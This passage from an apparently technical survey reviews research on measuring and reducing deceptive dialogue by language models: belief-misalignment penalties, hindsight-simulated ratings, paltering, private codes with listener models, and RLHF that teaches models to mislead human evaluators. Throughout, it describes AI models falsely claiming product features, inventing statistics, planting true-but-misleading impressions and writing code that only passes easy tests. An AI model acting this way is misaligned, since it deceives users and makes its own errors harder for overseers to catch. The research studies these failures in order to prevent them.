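LACIE and the log score both depend on how the listener judges the answer to one question, so neither penalizes a true answer that gives the listener a false belief about something else. Suppose a buyer asks a seller's chatbot whether parking is easy, and it truthfully replies that residents never have trouble parking. The buyer gives this a probability of 0.95, so the chatbot gets nearly the highest possible reward. But the buyer may also conclude that the house has a garage, when everyone parks on the street. Checking each claim for truth would not help, because each claim is true. A reward like that of *TruthRL* (2025), which trains models to answer correctly and to abstain when uncertain, would not help either.

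Researchers have tried two ways of rewarding a wider effect on the listener. One compares the listener's beliefs about a list of facts with the truth, before and after a conversation. The other lets the listener act on the speaker's advice and collects a rating after the listener has seen the result.

### Comparing beliefs before and after a conversation

Abdulhai, Cheng and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluating & Reducing Deceptive Dialogue from Language Models with Multi-Turn RL*, call their measure *belief misalignment*. It describes the world as a list of facts, each true (1) or false (0), such as whether a house has a garage. A separate language model reads the conversation and estimates what the listener believes about each fact. The score is the change in the listener's total distance from the truth, divided by the number of messages the speaker sent:

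misalignment = (1/n) · (Σᵢ |φᵢ − bᵢ(after)| − Σᵢ |φᵢ − bᵢ(before)|)

Here φᵢ is the true value of fact i, bᵢ is the listener's belief about it, and n is the number of messages. The score is positive if the listener ended up further from the truth and negative if they ended up closer. In one example, a buyer starts out believing that a house has all five features on the list, when it has only three. An honest seller corrects both errors, so the score over three messages is −2/3.

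Abdulhai and colleagues generated conversations between pairs of language models in four settings. A seller persuades a buyer to come to a house showing, a nutritionist advises a patient on how to have more energy, a charity worker asks someone to donate some or all of a $2 bonus, and two players bargain over books, hats and balls. Twenty people then rated the deceptiveness of 60 conversations, 15 from each setting. The table shows how closely five automatic measures followed these ratings.

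| Measure | What it captures | Correlation with human ratings |
|---|---|---|
| Deception rating | How deceptive a judge model finds each message, from 1 to 5 | 0.584 |
| Falsehood count | Share of messages that give false information | 0.609 |
| Deception count | Share of messages the judge model calls deceptive | 0.672 |
| Deceptive regret | Average size of the changes in belief, in either direction | 0.738 |
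| Belief misalignment | Net movement away from the truth | 0.788 |

The two measures based on the listener's beliefs came closest to the human ratings, but it is less certain which of the two is better. With 60 conversations, the 95% confidence interval around 0.788 runs from about 0.67 to 0.87, which includes 0.738. Deceptive regret does surprisingly well, since it ignores the truth and would give a high deception score to the honest seller described above.

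Judging messages one at a time is a poor way to detect deception when no message is false. In another example, a customer wants a light laptop with a long battery life and a touchscreen, but the laptop for sale has none of these. The sales agent says that it fits easily into a backpack, that most people get through a working day with moderate use, and that the display is vibrant and responsive. By the end, the customer believes the laptop has all three features. The deception count was 0, while belief misalignment was 0.6.

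### Training a seller to leave buyers better informed

Abdulhai and colleagues then used belief misalignment as a penalty in training, on the house task only. They first trained an 8-billion-parameter Llama model to imitate existing conversations. They then trained it to sell using Proximal Policy Optimization (PPO), a reinforcement learning method that limits how much each update can change the model. The penalty is applied at the end of a conversation, so an early message is judged by its effect on the buyer's final beliefs.

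The table gives results on conversations not used in training. KTO is a method related to DPO that learns from single replies marked as good or bad.

| Seller | Task reward | Belief misalignment (lower is better) |
|---|---|---|
| Base model | 0.52 | 0.42 |
| Instruction-tuned model | 0.53 | 0.49 |
| Imitation of conversations | 0.52 | 0.37 |
| Imitation of filtered conversations | 0.52 | 0.25 |
| KTO for task reward alone | 0.40 | 0.44 |
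| PPO against belief misalignment | 0.40 | 0.11 |

PPO reduced belief misalignment by 77.6% compared with the instruction-tuned model. Task reward fell by about a quarter, to 0.40, though Abdulhai and colleagues say this was not a significant sacrifice. Training for honesty may not have caused the drop, since KTO training for task reward alone also ended at 0.40. Imitating filtered conversations roughly halved the misalignment with almost no loss of task reward, so it is probably the better method to try first.

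The 77.6% is hard to interpret because it depends on where the scale's zero is, and the published scores are rescaled to run from 0 to 1. Raw scores on the house task generally range from −1 to 0.5. If the rescaling stretches that range evenly, a conversation that left the buyer's total error unchanged would score about 0.67. The instruction-tuned seller, at 0.49, would then also have left buyers better informed on average, and PPO would have moved the raw score from about −0.27 to −0.84, which is still a large improvement.

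Using the same measure as both the training penalty and the test is a further problem. The correlation of 0.788 comes from conversations by models that were not trained against the measure, and it may not hold for a model that was. Abdulhai and colleagues report no human ratings of the trained seller.

The scores on the house task are also odd without any training. Abdulhai and colleagues told eight models either to be honest with the buyer or to lie, and five got a worse score when told to be honest. Llama-3.1-70B-Instruct scored 0.75 when told to be honest and 0.47 when told to lie. Abdulhai and colleagues suggest that safety training made some models resist the instruction to lie, and that models trying to be honest added too many caveats. But the measure may also reflect something other than deception.

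### A garage that does not exist

Even if the measure captured beliefs perfectly, it could hide a half-truth, because it adds up the errors across all the facts. For example, a house might be big, have a backyard and be on a quiet street, but have no garage or basement. The buyer starts out 50% sure of each feature. The seller truthfully says that the house is big and has a backyard, then adds that residents never have trouble parking. The buyer becomes certain of the first two features and 90% sure of a garage.

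| Feature | True value | Belief before | Belief after | Change in distance |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Big | 1 | 0.5 | 1.0 | −0.5 |
| Backyard | 1 | 0.5 | 1.0 | −0.5 |
| Garage | 0 | 0.5 | 0.9 | +0.4 |
| Basement | 0 | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0 |
| Quiet street | 1 | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0 |

The total distance falls from 2.5 to 1.9. Averaged over three messages, that gives a score of −0.2. The conversation therefore counts as informative, even though the seller planted a false belief that may lead a buyer who needs a garage to waste a trip.

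The sum works better as a training penalty than as a test. Without the parking remark, the total distance would have fallen to 1.5, so a seller trained only on this score should learn to leave the remark out. But if the seller also earns a reward when the buyer comes to the showing, that reward may outweigh the penalty for leading the buyer to believe in a garage that doesn't exist. Dividing the sum by the number of messages weakens the penalty further, because a seller who has misled a buyer can halve the score by sending twice as many messages.

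One remedy is to count only the facts on which the listener has moved away from the truth. The parking remark then lowers the score by 0.4, and no number of true merits can offset it. Used alone, this penalty would teach the seller to say nothing, since silence gets a perfect score of 0, so whoever trains the model would have to add it to the original score. Penalising only the worst fact has the same drawback, and it also lets a seller who has caused one serious false belief add smaller ones without further penalty.

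Another remedy is to give more weight to the facts the buyer cares about. Abdulhai and colleagues vary the buyers' preferences, but their formula weights all facts equally. In the example, the score becomes positive once the garage has more than 2.5 times the weight of each other feature.

Proper scoring rules would also help, because they penalize confident errors more heavily. With squared instead of absolute distances, the total rises from 1.25 to 1.31, so the conversation counts as harmful. It also counts as harmful under the logarithmic score, which falls by 0.22 in total. A proper rule also gives a seller no reason to exaggerate when unsure of a fact.

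These scoring rules require a listener that reports probabilities. In the house, nutrition and charity conversations that Abdulhai and colleagues print, every belief is either 0 or 1, so absolute and squared distances are identical. If the listener model rounds both 0.5 and 0.9 up to 1, the parking remark has no measured effect.

The list of facts also limits the method, because a seller can create any impression of the roof without penalty if the roof isn't on the list. Abdulhai and colleagues kept their facts independent of one another. They recognise that a buyer who is truthfully told that a house has many bathrooms may wrongly infer that it has many bedrooms, but they left out such links because human annotators would have found them hard to judge. The training results therefore provide little evidence about half-truths that rely on links between facts.

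### What silence costs the speaker

The theory behind belief misalignment assumes a naive listener, who believes most of what the speaker states and learns nothing from what the speaker leaves out. Suppose the buyer wrongly believes that the house has a basement, and the seller never mentions a basement. The distance between the buyer's beliefs and the truth stays the same, so the seller is not penalized, though some philosophers count allowing someone to keep a false belief as deception. But the seller misses a gain, because correcting the error would have reduced the distance by 1.

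Scoring only the buyer's final beliefs would give this silence a lower score, but it would not change what the seller learns. A given buyer's starting distance is the same whatever the seller says, so subtracting it doesn't affect which of two equally long conversations scores better. To reward disclosure more, a builder would have to give extra weight to the facts that would change the buyer's decision.

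Real listeners also draw conclusions from what a speaker leaves out. A buyer who asks whether a street is quiet and hears only about the good bakery nearby will probably suspect that the street is noisy, as an RSA listener would. A language model that estimates the buyer's beliefs may or may not make the same inference.

An example from Abdulhai and colleagues shows that omissions are hard to measure. A charity worker talks at length about a planned community kitchen and never admits that the charity has not yet helped 100 children. They present the conversation's score of 0.25 as evidence that belief misalignment detects omissions. According to the beliefs they list, however, the donor thought the charity had helped 100 children before the conversation began, so the omission added nothing to the score.

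The score also rose because the donor came to believe, wrongly, that the charity was new and had high administrative costs, and because the donor stopped believing in the kitchen that the worker described throughout. The second change looks like a mistake by the model that estimated the donor's beliefs.

### Rating advice after seeing the outcome

A builder can avoid listing beliefs by looking at what happens when the listener acts on them. *RLHS* (Liang, Hu and colleagues, 2025) proposes *reinforcement learning from hindsight simulation*. In ordinary preference training, an evaluator rates a conversation as soon as it ends, so the rating depends on how well the evaluator expects the advice to turn out. The speaker can influence that expectation with false promises. With hindsight simulation, the evaluator sees a simulated outcome of the advice before rating the conversation.

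They express the difference as two ways of estimating the user's utility U:

foresight value = E[U(s, z)], with s drawn from the user's beliefs after the conversation

hindsight value = E[U(s, z)], with s drawn from a separate world model

Here s is the state of the world, such as whether a television has 8K resolution, and z is the user's state of mind after the conversation. In both cases, z determines what the user chooses. In the foresight value, z also determines what the user expects to get, so the speaker can raise that value just by raising expectations.

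The world model must not see the conversation, or the speaker could influence it too. It does not need to be very accurate, because its errors do not depend on what the speaker said, so the speaker gains nothing by trying to influence them.

Liang and colleagues tested the idea mainly in a simulated shop. A customer needs a product with a particular feature, wants to pay as little as possible, and has to ask a chatbot which of three options to buy. The customer's utility is

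- 0 for buying nothing
- −1 for buying a product without the required feature
- otherwise, the lowest price of any suitable product divided by the price paid.

In one test, the customer needed a television with 8K resolution. Options A and C had it and cost $1,860 and $1,438, respectively. Option B cost $1,010, but its listing did not give the resolution. Buying C has a utility of 1, and buying A has a utility of 1,438/1,860, or 0.77. A chatbot trained on immediate ratings claimed that B had 8K resolution, and the customer bought it. An evaluator judging the purchase right away would see a customer satisfied with a bargain, but the utility would be −1 if B turned out not to have 8K resolution. The chatbot trained with hindsight recommended C.

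A larger model, Llama-3.1-70B, played the customer to produce 10,000 preferences for training. It talked to the chatbots of two shops, decided what to buy, learned how the purchases turned out, and said which shop had given better service. The customer learned only about the chosen product under *partial hindsight*, but received all the information about the options under *oracle hindsight*.

The table shows results in the simulated shop for Llama-2-7B. Ratings run from −1 to 1.

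| Training | Customer's rating | Utility |
|---|---|---|
| DPO, immediate ratings | 0.95 | −0.51 |
| DPO, partial hindsight | 0.35 | 0.18 |
| PPO, immediate ratings | 0.97 | −0.71 |
| PPO, partial hindsight | 0.41 | 0.18 |
| PPO, partial hindsight, chatbot's own model predicts outcomes | 0.49 | 0.12 |

Customers of the chatbots trained on immediate ratings were almost perfectly satisfied, but they would have been better off buying nothing. PPO did more harm than DPO, probably because it keeps learning from new replies. Training on hindsight ratings made the customers' utility positive even when the 7-billion-parameter model had to predict the outcomes itself, as the theory suggests. That utility was still a modest 0.18, on a scale where a good purchase scores 1.

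The benefits extended a little beyond shopping. On a set of tests for made-up information, Llama-3-8B answered 44% of questions correctly before training, 43% after training on immediate ratings, and 50% after training with hindsight.

A simulation also has to run long enough for the harm to appear. Liang and colleagues prove a limit on the error from stopping early. If each step into the future counts for a fraction γ of the one before, stopping after N steps misjudges the difference in utility between two speakers by at most

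γ^(N+1) · (r_max − r_min) / (1 − γ)

where r_max and r_min are the highest and lowest rewards possible in a single step. With γ at 0.9 and rewards between −1 and 1, the limit is 2.2 after 20 steps and 0.09 after 50. Shopping is an easy case because one fact usually settles whether a purchase was good. Pension advice would be much harder, since a simulation might need to cover decades.

### What people thought of their purchases

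Liang and colleagues then had 200 people shop with a version of Llama-3-8B trained by DPO on either immediate ratings or partial hindsight. Each participant needed a product with a particular feature, asked the chatbot about features or prices, and decided whether to buy. They then rated the chatbot from 1 to 5. Buyers learned whether the product met their requirement, everyone rated the chatbot again, and buyers chose whether to keep or return the product.

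| | Trained on immediate ratings | Trained on partial hindsight |
|---|---|---|
| Rating before the outcome | 3.74 | 3.69 |
| Rating after the outcome | 2.65 | 3.71 |
| Utility | −0.16 | 0.43 |
| Regret rate | 0.64 | 0.23 |

The two chatbots received nearly identical ratings before the outcome, so a developer who collected only those ratings would have had no reason to prefer either one. For the chatbot trained on immediate ratings, these ratings were also unrelated to utility, while for the other chatbot, people who gave higher ratings had generally made better purchases.

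This is stronger evidence than the results for belief misalignment, because the people making the choices had no part in the training. The simulated customer also appears to have been a reasonable stand-in for people. In a separate study, it preferred the same shop as most participants in all ten scenarios, and its actions matched theirs 95% of the time. Still, the participants were spending imaginary money, and each purchase depended on a single requirement that the researchers assigned.

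### Half-truths that hindsight can miss

A listener who sees the outcome of a choice can detect a misleading answer only if it led to a bad choice and the listener finds out that the choice was bad. Liang and colleagues report a failure in which a customer wanted the cheapest dishwasher with adjustable racks. Options A and B both had them, at $950 and $770, and the listing for option C did not specify whether it did. The chatbot trained on partial hindsight said that A was the only suitable option. The customer bought A, found that the racks were adjustable, and had no way of learning that B would have saved $180.

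The paper describes this as withholding information, but the chatbot's claim about A was false. Oracle hindsight should reveal the error because the customer would also learn about B, but in practice people rarely learn about the products they did not buy.

Some false beliefs do not affect the choice. If the television buyer also comes away wrongly believing that option C can display high dynamic range, the utility of buying it is still 1. Belief misalignment would count that error if the feature were on its list. But it would treat an error about the garage the same whether or not the buyer owns a car, whereas hindsight reflects the difference. A builder with a list of facts and a way to simulate outcomes could penalise both false beliefs and bad outcomes.

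True but misleading answers can harm customers. In *Machine Bullshit*, Liang, Hu and colleagues (2025) used the same simulated shop to study such answers, which they call *paltering*, for example saying that a fund has historically had strong returns while leaving out its high risks. Paltering became 57.8% more frequent after training on immediate satisfaction. They also estimated how much utility customers lost with each of four kinds of misleading language, holding the other three constant. The loss associated with paltering rose from 0.49 before training to 0.89 after, while the loss associated with unsupported claims stayed at about 0.55.

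These estimates rely on a language model to judge which replies were paltering. It agreed with the majority of human judges 70% to 90% of the time, depending on the kind of misleading language, but the human judges often disagreed with each other. The comparison leaves out chatbots trained with hindsight, so it does not show whether that training reduces paltering. The improvements in the television and dishwasher examples came from fewer false claims about features.

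A more direct approach would be to train on pairs of replies that contain only true statements. For the buyer who asks about parking, one reply could be "Residents never have trouble parking", and the other "There's no garage, but residents never have trouble parking on the street." Both answer the question, but only the first is likely to make a simulated buyer believe there is a garage. DPO could then teach the speaker to prefer the second. Constructing such pairs would require asking the simulated buyer whether there is a garage, even though the real buyer never mentioned one.

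## Checking whether the speaker has learned to exploit its listener

A speaker can exploit a simulated listener in two ways. It may develop a private code, which is wording that works only on the listener it was trained with. Or it may become more persuasive in general, so that people also believe its wrong answers. Testing the speaker with a new listener will expose a private code, but persuasive wrong answers will probably convince the new listener too, so detecting them requires someone who knows which answers are right.

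### A private code with one listener

Wang, White and colleagues (2021), in *Calibrate your listeners! Robust communication-based training for pragmatic speakers*, produced a private code in a game simple enough to trace its cause. A speaker sees three images of coloured shapes and describes one of them so that a listener can pick it out. They first trained listener networks on correct captions and froze them. They then trained the speaker to minimise

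−log L(t | u)

where L(t | u) is the probability that the listener gives to the target image t after reading the description u. This is the logarithmic score again, with the sign reversed.

In one version, the speaker and listener shared a vocabulary of 15 tokens (words or parts of words), all useful for describing shapes. In the other, they used the vocabulary of GPT-2, an early language model, which has roughly 51,000 tokens. Random guessing would find the target 33% of the time.

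| | 15 tokens | 51,000 tokens |
|---|---|---|
| Success with the training listener on new games | 90% | 94% |
| Success with a new listener on new games | 80% | 36% |
| Share of the speaker's tokens that occur in the captions | 100% | 1% |

With the large vocabulary, the speaker almost stopped using words for shapes and colours, a change known as *semantic drift*. The listener it was trained with could still pick the right image from its strings of unrelated tokens, even in games the speaker had never seen. Testing on new questions, the usual way to detect overfitting, would therefore have missed the problem, which appeared only with a new listener.

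Wang and colleagues traced the drift to the listener's overconfidence. A well-calibrated listener that reads a meaningless string should give each image a probability of about one third. Their listener remained nearly certain of one image, so the speaker could search the huge vocabulary for strings that made the listener certain of the right image.

Their remedy was to average the probabilities of several listeners, each trained on different data from a different random starting point:

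L(t | u) = (1/n) · Σⱼ Lⱼ(t | u)

Suppose a meaningless string leads 10 of 30 listeners to give the target image a probability of 98%, while the other 20 strongly favor another image and give the target 1%. The average probability is 0.33, so the speaker's loss is 1.10, the same as if the string had conveyed nothing. If the speaker had been trained with only one of those ten listeners, the loss would have been 0.02. "Red circle" leads all 30 listeners to give the target 98%, so its loss stays at 0.02 and training favors it over the string.

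With 30 listeners, the share of tokens that belonged to the task rose from 1% to 48%, and the gap in success between training listeners and new ones closed. About half the tokens still had nothing to do with shapes. Wang and colleagues also tried training only one listener and making many variants of it with *dropout*, which switches off random parts of a network. This didn't help. The variants stayed confident about meaningless strings, probably because they shared the original listener's mistakes.

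A speaker built from a modern language model is unlikely to drift into gibberish, because it starts out fluent and the KL penalty keeps it near its starting point. Any private code it developed would consist of ordinary words. For example, the LACIE-trained speaker's "Duh" might raise Mistral-7B's confidence far more than a person's. This can be checked in the same way, by scoring the speaker with listeners that had no part in its training. An ensemble of listeners also needs members that make different mistakes. Thirty differently worded prompts to one language model would probably behave more like dropout than like 30 separately trained listeners.

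### Persuasion that works on people

An ensemble does not protect against wording that convinces every member. Wen, Zhong and colleagues (2024) showed in *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF* that ordinary training on human approval can produce such wording without anyone intending it.

The study used two tasks with reliable answer keys. In the reading task, a 7-billion-parameter Llama 2 model chose between two answers to a question about a long passage and argued for its choice. In the programming task, a model of similar size wrote a Python program. The study trained both models with PPO, using three rewards that stood in for human approval. For reading, one reward model was trained on people's judgements of similar arguments, and another on general preferences between chatbot replies. For programming, a program earned the reward if it passed the two easiest tests for the problem,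 because a pilot study had found that people mostly check programs with a few simple tests.

Afterwards, 35 experienced readers and 10 students with Python experience judged answers the model wrote before and after training, without knowing which version wrote each one. They had three minutes for each reading question and ten for each program, and were paid more for correct judgements. The last column counts only questions that both versions of the model got wrong.

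| Task and reward | Judgements that were wrong, before and after | Wrong answers that people accepted, before and after |
|---|---|---|
| Reading, judgements of similar arguments | 42.9% → 58.5% | 41.0% → 65.1% |
| Reading, general preferences | 40.8% → 48.2% | 46.7% → 70.2% |
| Programming, two easy tests | 31.3% → 45.7% | 29.6% → 47.9% |

People did worse than chance with the first reward. Their approval of the answers rose by 6 to 14 percentage points across the three settings, while the share of correct answers barely changed. Readers used their full three minutes in both conditions, and programmers spent slightly longer on the trained model's programs, so reduced effort doesn't explain the result.

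The trained reading model invented more plausible evidence, including statistics, and argued more consistently for its wrong answers. The untrained model sometimes began by defending one answer and ended by defending the other, which exposed the error. The trained programming model wrote code that was hard to follow, so people relied on their own tests, which the programs often passed. One such program passed every test its evaluator wrote but only 27% of the full set. The untrained model's program for the same problem passed 58% of the full set but failed the evaluator's first test.

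Wen and colleagues also repeated the training with the answer keys as the reward. This time correctness improved, while approval rose only slightly or fell. People's acceptance of wrong answers grew much less than in the original training. The reading model's arguments became unconvincing, since training did not reward convincing ones, and they left many readers unsure. People's confidence when judging programs became better calibrated.

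### What a correctness term fixes

Let a be the probability that the listener accepts an answer, and let y be 1 if the answer is right and 0 if it is wrong. Consider three possible rewards:

approval alone: a

approval plus a bonus for correctness: a + y

acceptance graded by correctness: a if the answer is right, −a if it is wrong

Suppose the speaker has a wrong answer and finds a way to raise a from 0.4 to 0.7, perhaps by inventing a source. The first two rewards both rise by 0.3, and only the third falls. Adding a bonus for correctness therefore still leaves the speaker rewarded for making a wrong answer more convincing. The reward has to penalize the speaker when the listener accepts a wrong answer, as LACIE's ranking and Band and colleagues' log score do.

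This protection covers only what the answer key checks. The programming reward in the experiment did test correctness, but it used only two easy tests, so the model learned to pass simple tests instead of solving the problem.

Many requests have no key at all. Suppose a fraction k of the training questions have one, and that on these a wrong answer earns −c·a, while on the rest every answer earns a. If the speaker cannot tell which questions have a key, each unit of extra acceptance for a wrong answer changes its expected reward by

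(1 − k) − k·c

which is negative only when k > 1/(1 + c). With c = 1, more than half the questions need a key. With c = 9, a tenth is enough. But a speaker can easily tell a trivia question from a request for pension advice, and could learn to be careful with one and persuasive with the other. The checked questions should therefore include every kind of request the speaker will receive.

For some requests, this check requires people to produce an answer key. In the reading task, three to five people working without a time limit settled each answer, which is too slow for every training question but feasible for a sample. Hindsight simulation can replace the answer key when a choice has a clear outcome. A long report on a disputed scientific question may have neither an answer key nor a clear outcome, and in that case a reward based on approval still encourages the speaker to be persuasive.

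### Whether simulated listeners respond as people do

Even a good answer key doesn't help if the listener responds to wording differently from people. Wang and Hu (2026), in *Can LLM User-Proxies Stand In for Humans in Reliance Measurement?*, compared language models with 50 people from an earlier experiment. Each participant saw the opening of an answer, such as "I'm certain it's" or "I'm not sure it's", and chose whether to rely on the answer or look it up. The table shows how often they relied on it, averaged over five subjects.

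| Listener | Strong wording | Moderate wording | Weak wording |
|---|---|---|---|
| People | 87% | 54% | 9% |
| Mistral-7B | 20% | 14% | 1% |
| Phi-3.5-mini | 93% | 93% | 77% |
| Qwen2.5-72B | 35% | 22% | 0% |
| Mistral Small | 43% | 33% | 11% |

The figures for the last two models are the probabilities they assigned to relying on the answer, while those for the first two come from sampled decisions. None of the models was among the strongest available in 2026, so newer ones may do better. But Mistral-7B's results are still relevant because Stengel-Eskin and colleagues trained LACIE's speakers on it. Their median threshold compensates for a listener that is too strict overall, but it can't correct how much the listener's reliance differs between phrases. People relied on strong wording over 30 points more often than on moderate wording, while for Mistral-7B the difference was about 5 points.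 Training with such a listener therefore does little to teach a speaker when to say "I'm certain" rather than "I think".

Models do better when they are asked only what a phrase means. In *Perceptions of Linguistic Uncertainty by Language Models and Humans*, Belem, Kelly and colleagues (2024) asked 94 people and ten models to read sentences in which someone believes that an event is, say, "likely" or "doubtful", and to estimate the probability that person had in mind. When nobody could know the truth, as with whether a stranger's boss has two pets, seven of the models agreed with the typical human reading better than the average individual did.

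The models did worse when they could know whether a statement was true. With general-knowledge statements, the six best models gave the same phrase a probability 7 points lower on average when the statement was false than when it was true, although they were asked only about the speaker's belief. People's readings shifted much less. On a larger set of science questions, the shift for Llama 3 70B was 17 points. LACIE masks the answer for this reason. Belem and colleagues also found that the models' readings varied less than people's, so even a panel of models would probably underestimate how much people disagree about a phrase.

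In conversation, a simulated listener's replies can depend more on what the model knows than on the role it has been given. *Do Simulated Users Push Back Like Real Users?* (Huang, 2026) compares real users' next messages with ones written by a model, in real conversations where a chatbot had either disagreed or agreed with something the user said. Real users objected after 20.5% of disagreements and 8.2% of agreements. GPT-6 Luna, playing the user, objected after 27.1% of each, responding mainly to whether the chatbot was right.

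| Chatbot's response | Real users who objected, chatbot right / wrong | GPT-6 Luna, chatbot right / wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Disagreed with the user | 19% / 24% | 21% / 49% |
| Agreed with the user | 7% / 12% | 16% / 58% |

In one conversation, the user argued that nothing ever falls into a black hole as seen from outside, and the chatbot agreed. The real user then repeated the argument, but GPT-6 Luna, playing the user, refuted it. A listener that objects to errors real people would believe would make a misleading speaker look safer than it is.

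Showing GPT-6 Luna examples of real replies didn't make it respond to agreement and disagreement as people do. Telling it to use only what the user had shown they knew, and to react to whether the chatbot agreed, reduced the effect of correctness only from 41 to 31 percentage points. Two Claude models responded to disagreement more like real users, though they objected far more often overall. A builder therefore has to test each simulator.

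### Listeners that repetition can persuade

Simulated listeners can also be too easy to persuade. In *A Model of Multi-turn Human Persuadability Using Probabilistic Belief Tracing*, Moore, Goodman and colleagues (2026) recorded how people's beliefs changed after each message from a persuasive language model, then compared three simulated listeners with those people. Two were prompted language models, one of which also received a description of how the listener's beliefs depended on each other. The third used a Bayesian network, which stores a probability for each belief and specifies how the beliefs affect one another. For every message, a language model extracts the arguments, each argument raises or lowers the relevant probabilities, and a language model then writes a reply that fits the new beliefs.

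Another language model rated how human each conversation looked, from 0 to 100. The two prompted listeners scored about 65 and 64, the Bayesian listener 81, and the real people 80. These ratings depend on that model's reliability, and a more direct test showed almost no difference between the listeners. Moore and colleagues gave each simulated listener a real person's initial beliefs and compared the outcome with that of another person who had started with similar beliefs. The average error was 0.143 for the Bayesian listener and 0.145 for both prompted ones.

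The prompted and Bayesian listeners differed most clearly in their response to a deliberately bad persuader that just repeated "This proposition is true" or "This proposition is false". The prompted listeners moved more in response to it than to GPT-5's arguments. In one conversation about internet censorship, repetition shifted a prompted listener's belief by 0.89, while GPT-5's arguments shifted it by less than 0.01. In a comparison of six persuaders, the repeater ranked first with one prompted listener, second with the other, and last with the Bayesian one. A speaker rewarded for moving the prompted listeners could therefore learn to repeat itself. The Bayesian listener avoids this problem but needs a separate network for every topic, and Moore and colleagues built 27 of them.

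### The choice of simulator and of people

Simulators also differ from people in customer-service experiments, though writing a customer's side of a conversation is harder than judging one answer. Zhou, Sun and colleagues (2026), in *Mind the Sim2Real Gap in User Simulation for Agentic Tasks*, had 451 people and 31 simulators take the same customer's role with the same AI agent. The best simulator scored 76.0 out of 100 on an index of similarity to human behaviour and ratings, while people compared with other people scored 92.7. The simulators were more cooperative than people and rated the conversations more favourably. Outside the GPT family, more capable models were not reliably more realistic. Adding a persona prompt based on these findings lowered one simulator's overall score from 70.9 to 64.6.

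Agreement between one simulator and one group of people may not hold for other simulators or groups. *Lost in Simulation* (Seshadri, Cahyawijaya and colleagues, 2026) reports that changing the model that played the customer moved the same agent's success rate from 67% to 76%. The gap between the agent's success with simulated and real customers, averaged across several levels of difficulty, was 12 percentage points for speakers of Standard American English and 20 for speakers of African American Vernacular English. Nobody has shown that interpretations of "probably" vary in the same way, but a test on one group would not detect such variation.

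A model that writes well may not be a good listener. In *How Hypocritical Is Your LLM judge?*, Sieker and Zarrieß (2026) tested 14 models in both roles. If a question asks the age of the current king of France, for example, a good speaker should point out that there is no king, and a good listener should recognise whether a reply has done so. Many models judged better than they wrote, which would be useful for training because their feedback could teach a skill they lack. However, a model can score higher as a judge without judging well. In one test, Mistral-7B rejected only 2% of false assumptions in its own replies, and when judging it agreed with human labels on just over 30% of replies, which is no better than guessing among the three labels.

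The gap was sometimes reversed, as when GPT-4.1 completed logical conclusions correctly 28 percentage points more often than it judged them correctly. Judging an item correctly also did not reliably predict writing a correct response to it. How well a model writes is therefore a poor guide to how well it will judge as a listener, so the builder should compare its judgements with people's on the task it will score.

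### A checking procedure

Before training, the builder can test the listener with small edits to existing replies. If the listener is meant to judge only the wording, replacing a right answer with a wrong one should not change its confidence. Repeating the answer three times should not change it either. The differences in its confidence between strong, moderate and weak wording should match the differences in people's ratings.

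The builder should also hold out several listeners from everything that shapes the speaker, including setting the acceptance threshold and choosing which version to keep. Some should come from other model families, since related models may share the same weaknesses. Listeners differ in how readily they accept answers, so the builder should compare the improvement over the untrained speaker with each listener. If AUROC rises from 0.55 to 0.75 with the training listener but only to 0.58 with the others, most of the gain probably comes from a private code between the speaker and the training listener. The natural remedy is to train with a more varied ensemble of listeners.

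People then need to read a sample of replies from before and after training, without knowing which are which. Zhou and colleagues recommend using simulators for broad comparisons and people for a smaller set that covers every domain and both easy and hard tasks. The sample should contain extra wrong answers. If the speaker is right 80% of the time, 100 random replies include only about 20 errors, and if people accepted 40% of those, the margin of error would be about 21 percentage points. With 100 errors the margin falls to about 10, and comparing two speakers with 100 errors each would reveal a change of about 14 points. The increases Wen and colleagues found, of 18 to 24 points, would show up clearly. A developer who finds a few replies convincing has learned little, because a persuasive speaker's wrong answers would also be convincing.

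If the improvement holds with the new listeners but people accept more wrong answers than before, adding listeners won't help. The builder has to change the reward or extend the answer key.

The builder should track the speaker's wording throughout training by counting how often common phrases, cited sources and personal memories appear in right and wrong answers. When a phrase becomes much more common, the builder can delete it from a batch of replies and measure how listeners' confidence changes. If the deletion lowers the training listener's confidence by 0.30 and other listeners' by 0.02, the phrase has become part of a private code between the speaker and the training listener. If it lowers every listener's confidence by 0.30 and the phrase is as common in wrong answers as in right ones, the speaker is using the phrase to persuade.

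## What the speaker gains and loses by saying it does not know

After LACIE training, the base models declined to answer 25% to 35% of the trivia questions, even though every reply in their training data contained an answer. Stengel-Eskin and colleagues count a reply as an abstention if their extraction prompt finds no answer in it. Most such replies say something like "I don't know", but irrelevant text counts too. One example in the prompt is a reply to a question about the planets that contains only a survey link.

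Each cell of the table gives results for the untrained model, the model trained on correctness alone, and the model trained with LACIE.

| Speaker | Abstentions | Accuracy on all questions | Accuracy on answered questions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mistral-7B base | 1% / 9% / 25% | 0.55 / 0.56 / 0.45 | 0.59 / 0.61 / 0.60 |
| Llama3-8B base | 13% / 10% / 35% | 0.49 / 0.58 / 0.39 | 0.56 / 0.64 / 0.61 |
| Llama3-70B base | 13% / 12% / 33% | 0.58 / 0.68 / 0.46 | 0.66 / 0.78 / 0.69 |
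| Mistral-7B chat | 14% / 6% / 29% | 0.43 / 0.46 / 0.37 | 0.50 / 0.49 / 0.53 |
| Llama3-8B chat | 3% / 9% / 8% | 0.62 / 0.54 / 0.57 | 0.64 / 0.60 / 0.63 |
| Llama3-70B chat | 2% / 5% / 5% | 0.74 / 0.71 / 0.73 | 0.76 / 0.75 / 0.76 |

The 1% for the untrained Mistral-7B base model is probably a misprint, since its two accuracy figures imply that it left 5% to 8% of the questions unanswered.

### How abstention could arise without examples

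Stengel-Eskin and colleagues call the abstentions emergent and do not trace their cause. A likely but untested explanation is that they come from training on pairs in which a doubtful reply beats a confident wrong one. DPO makes the whole preferred reply more likely, including openings such as "I'm not sure". In ordinary text, people who write "I'm not sure" often go on to say that they can't help, so a speaker that has learned to start with doubt may finish without an answer. The trained model's reply about Diana Ross fits this pattern, since it began by saying that it wasn't sure and ended by asking for more information about the album.

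Training also makes confident wrong answers less likely. DPO does not specify which replies should replace them, so some of the lost probability may go to replies with no answer. This could explain why abstentions also rose slightly when Mistral-7B was trained on correctness alone, but the much larger rise under LACIE suggests that rewarding doubt matters more.

The Llama3 chat models abstained about as often after LACIE as after correctness training. Stengel-Eskin and colleagues suggest that these models abstained so little to begin with because their developer had trained them not to refuse reasonable questions. LACIE may not have changed that tendency.

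### What the abstentions cost

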